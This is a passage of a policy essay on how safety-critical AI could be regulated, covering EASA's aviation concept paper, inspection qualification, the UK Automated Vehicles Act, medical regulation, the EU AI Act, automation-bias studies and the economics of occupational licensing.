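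No examiner could offer a guarantee like this about a person. But it covers only the points on the grid, not the situations between them, and the horizontal system assumes that both aircraft fly at one fixed speed. The full versions have up to 10,000 times as many situations. The method also requires an answer for every case in advance. No table lists every image of a pedestrian, and a risk assessment often has no single right answer.

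For most systems, then, developers must make a looser argument from data, tests and safeguards, and nobody has yet settled how they should do it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives but provides no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. A joint European and American industry standard, ED-324, should fill part of the gap, but Tan described it as still a draft in October 2026.

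The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI should meet the same certification standards as any other aircraft system, and that AI nobody can understand is unsuitable. It also warned against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Pilots have jobs to protect, but they would also have to take over when a Level 2 system went wrong.

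### What Issue 03 adds

In June 2026 EASA proposed Issue 03, the third version of its concept paper, the guidance from which it develops its rules. Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be somewhere else or "not present during the operation" (EASA, 2026). It also covers more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts.

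According to mefby, Issue 03 offers two substitutes for a person in the cockpit. With remote oversight, someone elsewhere intervenes when the system alerts them. With delegated oversight, a separate automated system monitors the AI. Remote oversight fails if the AI does not detect that it needs help. Delegated oversight avoids this problem as long as the monitoring system doesn't share the AI's blind spots, but that system will also need certifying.

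Issue 03 would also introduce credit for benefits. Regulators have traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails. Under Issue 03, if a developer showed that an AI system makes flying safer overall, an EASA board could lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though not for the most catastrophic failures. The reasoning is sound, because a warning system that sometimes fails can still save more lives than having none. But developers would have to estimate the benefit before the system has been in service, when the estimate is least reliable. Issue 03 would also let a system run in "shadow operations" to collect real-world data, so equipment rules can include a trial period similar to the AI residency that supporters of licensing want.

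Even complete approval of a Level 3 system would not settle what the system is allowed to do. In *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (World Economic Forum, 2026), Eding Yi argues that aviation must also define the authority under which such machines operate. An air taxi may be able to work out a new route in mid-flight, but somebody still has to decide whether it may take that route.

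### What has become law

EASA's framework was not yet binding in autumn 2026. Comments on the November proposal closed in March, but EASA had not published its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal would adapt the general rules to particular fields such as airworthiness and air traffic control. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists the regulations on licensing pilots and controllers for amendment, so people who work with AI may also face new requirements. Consultation on Issue 03 ended on 12 August. Meanwhile, EASA can write special conditions for individual projects, and its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) describes it as already doing so.

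EASA's proposal is meant to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted to postpone those requirements for stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026).

The same package took machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies high-risk duties directly. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the separate rules for machinery. Manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object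 that a standard cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. Equipment certification can be no stricter than the requirements it is based on, and Europe has not finished writing those for AI in machinery.

### Testing the inspector and the software together

Aviation regulators approve the aircraft and license the pilot separately, while European nuclear inspection has a tradition of judging people and equipment as parts of one system. Inspectors use non-destructive testing to look for cracks without cutting a part open, for example by sending ultrasound through a weld. The result depends on the equipment, the written procedure and the person who interprets the signals, so even a skilled inspector cannot find a crack that the ultrasound doesn't reach.

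The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) recommends qualifying all three. The applicant first writes a technical justification, which uses physics, modelling and past results to explain why the method should find the flaws that matter. Trials on test pieces with known flaws follow. An open trial tests whether the procedure and equipment can reveal the flaws, so the inspector may know where they are. The inspector then takes a blind trial, which tests whether they can find flaws without that knowledge.

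ENIQ's Recommended Practice 13, published in 2021, gives guidance on machine learning and fits the software into the existing scheme. The technical justification has to cover the model and its training data, and the trials need flaws that were not used to develop it. If inspectors take the blind trial with the software running, examiners can also see whether the inspectors overlook cracks that the software fails to mark, which separate tests of the person and the product would not show.

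Inspection also has a clear measure of success. A common target is to show, with 95% confidence, that a system finds at least 90% of flaws of a certain size. Finding 29 out of 29 flaws is enough, because a system that found only 90% would find all 29 less than 5% of the time. Cracked test pieces are expensive to make, so few people are tested on hundreds of them, but software can be tested on thousands of recorded signals at little cost.

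Joint qualification suits nuclear plants, where the welds are well documented and the operator can justify the cost. A hospital with hundreds of clinicians and dozens of tools would find it difficult to copy, since it would have to retest everyone who used each new tool. It could still test a sample of its staff with each high-risk tool.

### A human standard for a vehicle

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines the two approaches differently, authorising the vehicle but taking the safety standard from human drivers. A self-driving vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling or monitoring it. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims for such vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

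Similar words appear in the law on careless driving, which drivers break when they fall below the standard of a competent and careful driver. This standard is higher than average human performance, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest.

The Act also changes who is responsible for the driving. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer or software developer, which must be of good repute, financially sound and able to meet its duties. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", generally cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over when the vehicle signals them to, provided they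 have enough time to respond. A licensed operator must oversee any vehicle that can complete journeys without a user-in-charge. The government can fine the companies involved and suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

Some of this, particularly the test of good repute, looks more like licensing than product approval. But unlike the licensing proposals in medicine, the Act leaves the vehicle as equipment, not a legal driver, and gives the driver's duties to companies. It also avoids an arrangement that Ståhl and Romani fear, in which workers answer for software failures they could neither see nor control. The government has planned to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, so the Act's standard has had little testing so far.

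### When the tool has no single use

All these schemes depend on a stated use, which general-purpose AI does not have. American medical regulation shows the difficulty most clearly.

The FDA reviews a medical device for its intended use. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result that no doctor has to interpret. The authorisation specified the camera and covered only adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with the eye disease. Because the use was narrow, one trial could cover it. The maker enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The system detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest.

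A language model that answers any medical question would need such a trial for every condition and type of patient, and for the many ways of phrasing a question. Most medical AI reaches the American market after its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. An open-ended model cannot easily use this route because it has no obvious predecessor.

Intended use also depends heavily on what the maker claims. A company that sells a general chatbot and tells customers not to use it for diagnosis may stay outside device regulation, even if many of them describe their symptoms to it every day. A company can therefore face more scrutiny for building a careful medical product than for selling a general chatbot that people use in the same way.

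According to mefby, EASA's Issue 03 treats artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost any task, as something no one can currently certify. Issue 03 does cover large language models, but only under strict limits on how much harm a failure could do.

### Narrowing the use, or approving the site

One reply is to certify an application rather than the underlying model. Nolla's acne service in Utah, for example, has a short list of permitted treatments, and a regulator could test it as equipment whatever else its model can do. The developer would have to block other uses in the software itself, since a warning in the manual would not stop a hurried clinician. It would also have to freeze the model, except for changes the regulator had approved in advance.

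Tan goes further by checking the output. In a trial on the design of a wing spar, one of a wing's main beams, he divided the work into 17 units and decided for each whether AI should take part and how to check it. AI wrote a program that generated the spar's geometry. The geometry had to pass 23 fixed checks before it could enter the analysis, and it passed them all at the first attempt. Conventional software then calculated the stresses. Some of the values looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation had settled on a stable answer, so those results went to an engineer for judgement.

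With a gate like this, the range of other things the model can do matters much less. But the gate is only as good as the program's checks are at capturing what the engineer needs, and a shape can pass every check while failing a requirement that nobody wrote down. Many safety tasks have no such gate. For example, a program can confirm that every heading in a risk assessment has been filled in, but it can't confirm that the assessment has found every hazard.

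Another reply is to approve the use of AI one site at a time. *Regulation of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Jackson, Sendak and colleagues, 2025) takes American clinical laboratories as its model. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, before a laboratory reports a test's results to patients, it must verify on its own premises that the test is as accurate and precise as the manufacturer claims, even if the FDA has cleared it. If the laboratory modifies a test, it must produce more evidence. Outside organisations regularly test most laboratories with samples whose values are undisclosed, and inspectors visit about every two years.

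A hospital under similar rules would try an AI tool on its own patients before relying on it, and an outside body would periodically send the hospital test cases. This would help with general-purpose models because each hospital would state how it uses the model when the developer hasn't specified a use. It would also catch tools that work well in one place and badly in another, as critics say the Epic Sepsis Model did.

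The scheme would be hardest on the places with the fewest staff. A rural clinic might take months to collect 300 suitable cases, and even if the tool made no serious errors, the clinic could rule out only an error rate above about 1%. Clinics could pool their results, but then they would lose some of the local evidence that site-by-site approval is meant to provide. Someone at each site would also need to know how to run the checks and when to stop using the tool. The laboratory law deals with this by setting qualifications for the laboratory's director, who is responsible for the quality of its results.

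## The case for certifying only people

American laboratories have to check each test they use, but they also need a qualified director who is responsible for the results. Supporters of certifying only people would rely mainly on someone like that director. They would examine and license whoever directs the work, and treat AI as one of that person's tools. Regulators would not have to test every new model or decide what a general-purpose model is for. The professional would decide whether to use a model for each task, as they already do with a textbook or a spreadsheet.

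The argument depends partly on skill, but more on independence. On an American construction site, a "competent person" must inspect a trench every day before anyone works in it, and again after heavy rain. The regulations define a competent person as someone who can identify hazards and has the authority to correct them promptly. If the walls look likely to collapse, the workers must leave the trench.

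Software could probably learn to spot a cracking trench wall from photographs, but if it kept stopping the job, the contractor could raise its alarm threshold or buy a less sensitive product. The contractor can pressure or sack a human inspector, but cannot adjust what the inspector believes. A certified inspector also has reasons to resist, because they owe duties to the workers and the certifying body can take away the certificate they need for their next job.

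Pilots make the same argument about themselves. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* describes the airline pilot as the "safety conscience" of air transport and an independent decision-maker. A captain who thinks the weather is too dangerous can refuse to take off, even if the airline would prefer to fly.

This is a good reason to keep a person with the power to stop the work. It is a weaker reason to leave the tool uncertified, because a certifier could forbid the contractor from changing the alarm threshold, and people often give in to commercial pressure even when they are certified.

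### Who holds this view

The Board of Canadian Registered Safety Professionals (BCRSP), which certifies safety specialists, comes closest to the strict view that only people should be certified. Its guidance page for certificate holders, *Artificial Intelligence and Professional Safety Practice*, includes the heading "AI is a tool, not a professional". The board imagines a safety professional whose employer asks them about a hazard they have never dealt with. They get an AI agent to suggest controls and write the policy documents, think the result looks rather good, and circulate it. Several weeks later, they learn it was incomplete.

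The board's objection is that this person had no way to judge the answer. Its code of ethics tells members to do only work that their training and experience equip them for, and AI "does not magically expand your scope of practice". (A note at the bottom discloses that an AI agent helped generate ideas for the page.)

The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), a membership body, adopted a similar position in September 2024. According to ASSP's *The Role of AI in the Future of Work and Safety*, AI should "enhance [occupational safety and health] professionals' skills, not replace human judgment and decision-making". The society wants these professionals to oversee any AI that identifies or corrects hazards.

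Pilots' unions have worked out in more detail what staying in charge would involve. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) published a joint paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, in December 2025. They want AI to "only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome", and to show how it selected the options and how confident it is in them. The pilot would choose one, or none, and start any action. The unions also argue that people who remain accountable for an outcome must keep a matching degree of control and understanding. They warn that a pilot who shared decisions with a system might start choosing whatever shifts the blame instead of whatever is safest.

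American doctors are more divided than their official position suggests. In March 2026 Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, asked the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest organisation of doctors, to draft model laws against licensing AI "providers". Her proposal reached the June meeting of the AMA's House of Delegates, its policymaking body, along with two others. The AMA's *Reference Committee B (A-26)* (2026) contains the proposals, the committee's compromise and the policy that delegates finally adopted:

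| Text | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Resolution 238, proposed | Laws prohibiting AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool, or as a substitute for a physician in managing care |
| Resolution 246, proposed (Tyroch's text) | Model laws against AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and against independent licences for AI |
| Resolution 249, proposed | Regulation and licensing of autonomous clinical AI, under direct physician supervision |
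| Committee's alternative | The prohibition from Resolution 238, plus a study of licensing |
| Adopted policy | No prohibition; AI to work with the physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician"; a study of licensing |

The AMA's adopted policy is still titled "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence", although its text no longer prohibits such practice. In the policy, the AMA also calls for auditable evidence that the tools are safe and effective, and for appropriate regulation. The AMA therefore wants doctors in charge but has not ruled out licensing AI.

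On 30 July 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations wrote to the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the state bodies that license doctors. Prompted by Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, they urged the boards to oppose such systems until someone had reviewed their legality and safety. "No software application holds a medical license," they wrote, and no AI system takes on professional duties. They also acknowledged a weakness in their position, which is that hospitals under pressure to work quickly may turn a doctor's review into a formality. To keep oversight "substantive, not symbolic", they asked boards to require records of when clinicians override or reject the AI's output.

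Most of these organisations would not be satisfied with certifying only people. The pilots also want the AI certified, and Public Citizen wants medical boards to coordinate with federal device regulators. The organisations all believe that a qualified human must make the decision. The two safety bodies do not ask for the tool itself to be approved, and their members work in a field where language models already draft the documents, according to the British survey.

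### Could an AI be the "competent person"?

British employers must appoint at least one competent person to help them meet their health and safety duties. The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 define competence as having "sufficient training and experience or knowledge and other qualities" to help properly, but don't require a certificate. The owner of a small, low-risk shop may well be competent, while a chemical plant would need a specialist. The employer must prefer a competent employee to an outside consultant, and must make sure the people it appoints have enough time and resources.

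An AI tool can't be an employer's competent person, however much it knows about safety. In British legislation "person" covers humans and organisations but not software, so an employer who named a chatbot to the role would not have appointed anyone.

The appointed person can still use AI, which makes the rule weaker than it seems. Suppose a warehouse manager with a few days' safety training has a language model write all the risk assessments. The manager might produce better documents than before. But the regulations require the manager's own training, knowledge and other qualities to be sufficient, and the BCRSP's scenario suggests that they may not be. If the model leaves out the danger of a racking collapse, someone has to know enough about racking to notice the omission.

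A company that sells AI-generated safety advice is a harder case. A company is a legal person, and employers already hire consultancies to provide competent help. If a consultancy's software did nearly all the work, it would be unclear whose training and experience counted. Such a consultancy would resemble the companies that the American bills would license to provide care through AI, except that no British regulator would have examined it first.

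The requirement for enough time may matter most. An employer who appoints a competent adviser but gives them forty AI-written assessments to approve in an afternoon has made the job nearly impossible.

### Training people to use the tool

A certificate earned before AI arrived is no evidence that its holder can use AI well. Supporters of certifying only people therefore usually add that users need training on the tool, including how it fails. IFALPA asks for robust training to prevent pilots from relying too much on automated systems, and for pilots to be able to override those systems instantly.

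Professionals still need a lot of training in AI. Many ASSP members told the society that they lack knowledge of AI, and they asked for help with verifying information and writing better questions. The AMA's policy on AI-written medical notes calls training "highly recommended" before doctors use AI in the medical record (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*), but hospitals do not have to follow that recommendation.

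The European Union made training compulsory, then weakened the rule. From February 2025, Article 4 of its AI Act required companies that supply or use AI to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage training. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Parliament objected and the two sides compromised.

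The compromise is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect in late July. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering what their staff already know and where they will use the AI. They do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers justified this by saying that a strict duty did not suit every company and placed an extra burden on small ones. That may be true, but a one-hour webinar could now arguably satisfy the rule in a chemical plant as well as in an office.

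The AI Act requires more when a system counts as high-risk. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong or to miss what the machine misses. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, shows that the 2026 amendments did not change these oversight rules.

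Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must then assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The inclusion of authority is welcome, since an overseer who needs a manager's permission to stop the system has little control over it. But the Act doesn't define the necessary competence or require anyone to test it. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

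These oversight rules do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as certain systems for managing workers, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A language model that drafts risk assessments probably falls into neither group, so only the softened literacy duty would apply.

Machinery also falls partly outside the Act. The safeguards to be added to the machinery rules must reflect the Act's design requirements, so the maker of an AI-driven forklift should have to design it so that a person can oversee it. But the safeguards need not reflect Article 26, which requires the employer to choose a competent overseer. Older EU law still requires employers to train workers on the equipment they use, but it was not written to address automation bias.

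### Does a qualified person catch the machine's errors?

The argument so far depends on competent people noticing errors when they check an AI tool's output. Several experiments have tested this by giving trained professionals advice that the researchers knew was bad.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 cases, the researchers had made 12 of these ratings wrong. When the rating they saw was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time, and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%.

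Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more often than right when the supposed AI gave them a false suggestion. They could clearly do the task, since they rated most of the other cases correctly. The test was artificial in some ways, as the radiologists had no patients in front of them and faced no consequences for mistakes. False suggestions were also far more common than they would be with a good tool, which should have made them easier to suspect.

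Training in AI did not stop doctors from being misled by its errors in a randomised trial from Pakistan. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw only correct advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

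Every doctor in this trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done worse. But the effect was still large after 20 hours of training, which is far more than most employers will provide under the new Article 4.

A German study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, is more reassuring. In it, 28 pathology specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 7% of cases they abandoned a correct first answer because the AI was wrong, but overall the AI improved their estimates. The results may be better than those of the mammography experiment partly because the pathologists had already committed to an answer when they saw the advice.

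Pilots, like doctors, can be misled by automated systems. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes a simulator study of 25 airline pilots in which the cockpit's automated system falsely reported an engine fire while other instruments showed nothing wrong. Every pilot who got the false alarm shut the engine down. Several later remembered confirming signs that had not been there.

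The case for certifying people rests partly on the idea that accountability makes them check, which the same study tested. Telling pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt personally responsible checked more and made fewer errors. If that finding holds more widely, a professional culture that produces such people is worth protecting, but the threat of discipline may add little while they are working.

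As AI tools improve, their mistakes also become harder to catch, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for objects such as hand tools in images like those from a baggage scanner. Volunteers missed 7% of these objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later work with newly trained airport screeners found the same pattern. A safety adviser whose AI makes a serious mistake once in 200 documents faces much the same problem.

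### When imperfect checking is good enough

Using AI with imperfect checking may still be safer than not using it at all. Suppose an adviser working alone misses 10% of serious hazards, and an AI draft omits 5%. If the adviser checked the draft as carefully as they would have done the whole job, and their errors were independent of the draft's, they would miss one tenth of its omissions, or 0.5% of all hazards. If the polished draft made them less attentive, so that they caught only 40% of its omissions, they would miss the other 60%, or 3% of all hazards. That is six times as many as with careful checking, but still far fewer than the 10% the adviser would miss alone.

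With the same lazy check, the result reverses once the AI misses more than about 17% of hazards (10% divided by 0.6), and the pair does worse than the adviser alone. These figures are invented, but the calculation depends on how often this tool is wrong and how often its users notice, and a personal certificate provides neither figure. An employer could measure both, but if only people are certified, nobody outside the company has to measure either.

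Leaving tools uncertified has a serious flaw, because a professional can only decide how carefully to check a tool if someone has found out how reliable it is. The pilots' unions accept this, which is why they want certified systems as well as certified pilots.

### Losing the skill to check

A person might also get worse at checking over time. The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where four endoscopy centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. They counted how many found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

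Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. A drop of six percentage points in three months would be a worrying effect of any tool, and it would put patients at a disadvantage whenever the AI was unavailable.

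The study was observational, so something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. The centres' colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also very little time for an expert to lose a skill, and the doctors may have paid less attention when the highlighting was off. The outcome for the patient is the same whatever the cause, but tiredness would call for a lighter schedule and inattention for a different routine.

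People in aviation have worried about this for longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and removed varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft and scan their instruments quite well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. People need those abilities to notice when a machine has gone wrong.

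The finding is directly relevant to medicine. Existing AMA policy calls for a "qualified human" in most AI-influenced decisions. The text that Tyroch attached to her proposal defines this as a licensed physician able to "independently provide the same medical service without the aid of AI". This definition is sensible and stricter than the AI Act's, but a doctor could meet it when the AI is installed and no longer meet it a year later.

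### Can training and workload limits preserve checking?

Defenders of certifying only people reply that the experiments' results reflect bad working arrangements, which employers can change. Some evidence supports this reply, though much of it is older and comes from laboratories.

Letting people experience an automated tool's failures seems to prepare them better than warning them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Some saw it make a few wrong diagnoses during training, while the rest were only told that it could. The first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training did not remove the risk that people would follow a wrong one. A safety regulator could therefore require courses in which the AI makes realistic mistakes.

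Workload limits also have decent support. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people neglect to monitor a machine mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. They also found that neither experts nor novices could avoid automation bias through training or instructions alone. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure did not make their pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

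Another option is to make people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Radiologists who recorded their answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The method protects independent judgement, but it also leads people to reject some good advice. It takes about as long as doing the job without AI, so it won't suit employers who bought the tool to save time.

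There is limited evidence that practice without AI preserves skill. People plausibly keep the skills they use, which is why reactor operators have to spend a set number of hours at the controls. But the Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, and their unassisted detection rate still fell. If the fall was a loss of skill, a good deal of ordinary practice did not prevent it. Practice might work better with feedback, for instance if a colleague or the AI reviewed the recording afterwards and showed the doctor what they had missed.

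Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into the scans of real bags, then shows screeners whether they caught the fakes. Screeners see apparent threats more often as a result, and the employer gets a running measure of each screener's attention. An employer could similarly plant known errors in AI-drafted risk assessments, provided it removed the errors before anyone used the documents.

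The human check still has value, but an employer has to design it, pay for it and measure it. The current professional positions mostly don't call for this, apart from Public Citizen's demand for records.

### What the certificate attests when AI did the work

Suppose a certified safety adviser signs a risk assessment that a language model wrote. A site manager who sees the signature will probably assume that the adviser could have written the assessment, and that they checked it properly for omissions. The certificate supports only the first assumption, and only if the certification covered this hazard and the adviser still remembers the material. It doesn't show how carefully they read the draft.

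Certifiers could test that ability directly by giving candidates ten AI-written risk assessments, some with an important hazard removed, and recording which omissions the candidates find. The result would be better evidence of how well someone can do a modern adviser's work than an essay on the principles of risk assessment. But it would also depend on the tool, because someone who is good at spotting one model's mistakes may miss its successor's mistakes, which could be rarer and harder to notice.

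Candidates would still need an examination without AI, because people who trained with it from the start may never have learned to do the job alone. Certifiers also have to check the evidence they collect after the examination. The BCRSP has introduced AI disclosure statements for applicants and for members' continuing training records. Without these statements, the board could renew a certificate based on work that the holder's software did.

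For everyday work, the most useful evidence would be a record like the one Public Citizen wants from doctors: what the AI recommended, what information it used and what the human did in response. An employer or certifier could use it to distinguish people who review the AI's work from those who only sign it. If an adviser has approved 400 drafts without changing a word, someone should check a few of them.

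## The case against mandatory certificates, and their record among human workers

Proposals to license AI, to certify it as equipment or to certify its users all assume that formal approval makes dangerous work safer. Many economists doubt this even for human workers. They argue that licences raise prices and protect existing holders from competition, and often do little to improve the quality of the work.

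Licences raise prices by keeping people out of a trade. When a building boom increases the demand for wiring, workers from other trades can't meet it without years of training, so electricians' pay goes up. *Life, limbs, and licensing* (Kleiner and Park, 2014) linked local licences for American electricians to a wage premium of about 12%, on top of any effect of state rules. The exams can also be very hard to pass. *Occupational Licensing and Injuries and Death in Construction* (Kleiner and Park, 2010) cites research from the early 1970s in which Chicago's electricians had a lower pass rate than candidates for the Illinois bar.

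Kleiner and Park also explain how trades get such laws passed. Each member of a trade gains a lot from a licence, while each customer loses only a little. The trade's association can therefore raise money and lobby the legislators who run the relevant committees, with little organised opposition.

Licensing requirements may have little to do with danger. In Wisconsin, ambulance technicians need 28 days of training, while barbers and cosmetologists need 420, according to the Mercatus Center's *The State of Occupational Licensure in Wisconsin*. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that sues governments over licensing rules, has publicised an estimate that Wisconsin's licences cost consumers $1.93 billion a year. The researchers who made the estimate call much of the system "rank protectionism" and campaign against it, so the figure deserves some caution.

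Licensing can also delay safer methods. Kleiner and Park give the example of plastic wiring, which may need a different safety procedure from copper. If a licensing board is slow to update its rules, electricians must keep using the old procedure or risk their licences. Similarly, a better AI model might wait months for approval while hospitals and factories kept using a worse one. Large developers could withstand a long wait more easily than smaller competitors. Professionals whose work AI could do might welcome the delay, which is why the Cicero Institute wants to make restrictions hard to pass.

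### What would replace the certificate

Sceptics would rely mainly on making the companies that build and use AI pay for the harm it causes. A company that expects to pay has a reason to test its tool in whatever way finds the most faults, and no regulator has to guess which examination an AI should pass. Insurers would charge more for tools with bad records. Industry bodies could offer certificates that buyers were free to ignore, and regulators would watch the results and intervene where people got hurt.

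The best evidence for this approach comes from workers' compensation, which pays injured employees without requiring proof that the employer was at fault. Insurers commonly charge employers more if their workers make more claims. Kleiner and Park cite an estimate by the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi that workers' compensation laws cut deaths at work by about a third, a much larger effect than safety standards had. However, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a review of 100 studies, did not confirm the benefits that earlier reviews had reported for economic incentives.

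Insurance would also be harder to price for AI, because insurers have decades of claims from roofers but none from a model released last month. An insurer would have to test the model or ask for someone else's test results, and might then refuse to cover companies that used an untested one. Passing the test would then amount to a private certificate that companies could not easily do without.

Sceptics can fairly cite crane certification as a voluntary standard that spread because people found it useful. In 1996 the National Commission for the Certification of Crane Operators (NCCCO) launched the first nationally accredited certificate for American crane operators. According to the National Safety Council's *Certification in Crane Operations*, contractors, clients, insurers and some states were asking for certificates well before federal law required them.

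The main objection to relying on liability is that money can't undo a death, and the legal process is slow. In 2008 a crane belonging to Deep South Crane & Rigging collapsed in Texas and killed four people. A federal review commission found in 2012 that the operator had not been qualified to use that crane, and an appeals court upheld the finding in 2013. An AI developer might replace its model several times in that time. By the time a court ruled on the first accident, copies of the faulty model might have caused many more, and the developer might have no money left.

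But the American workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), acknowledges in *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2018) that the Deep South operator was certified for that type of crane. The risk of irreversible harm is a good reason to check competence before work starts, provided the check would catch the problem.

### Electricians, ambulance crews and midwives

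Kleiner and Park looked for such a benefit among electricians. They gave each state's law one point for each of five requirements: a minimum age or level of education, an apprenticeship, a written exam, a practical exam and continuing education. Between 1992 and 2007, the number of states that licensed electricians rose from 38 to 45, and some other states tightened their rules. Kleiner and Park used confidential federal records to see whether injuries and deaths changed as the laws did. They adjusted for unemployment, union coverage and the injury rate of construction labourers, who needed no licence.

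They found no systematic effect on how often electricians got hurt, how long they stayed off work or how many died. Each extra licensing requirement was associated with about one more reported injury per 100 electricians, perhaps because licensing made firms record more minor injuries. Their earlier report, which also covered plumbers, had found some reduction in injuries in its strictest tests. Continuing education seemed to shorten electricians' absences in the earlier report and lengthen them in the later one. These reversals between two analyses of much the same records suggest that the records can't be used to detect a modest effect either way.

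The figures for practical exams are weak evidence of the exams' effect. States with such an exam appeared to have fewer injuries but more deaths. Kleiner and Park's own survey of the laws lists only Alabama and Arizona as having one, and neither state changed its rule during the period. Anything else unusual about those two states could have produced the difference.

The estimates for deaths were also imprecise. For state licensing, the margin of error was about one death per 10,000 electricians in either direction, which is too wide to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Kleiner and Park counted only harm to electricians, so they could not measure benefits to the public, such as preventing house fires. Safety takes up about a tenth of an electrician's class time. Much of the rest is about wiring a building correctly, and bad wiring mostly endangers the people who use the building later.

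Part of the funding came from the research arm of the building trades unions, whose members tend to benefit from licences, so the funding at least does not suggest hostility to licensing.

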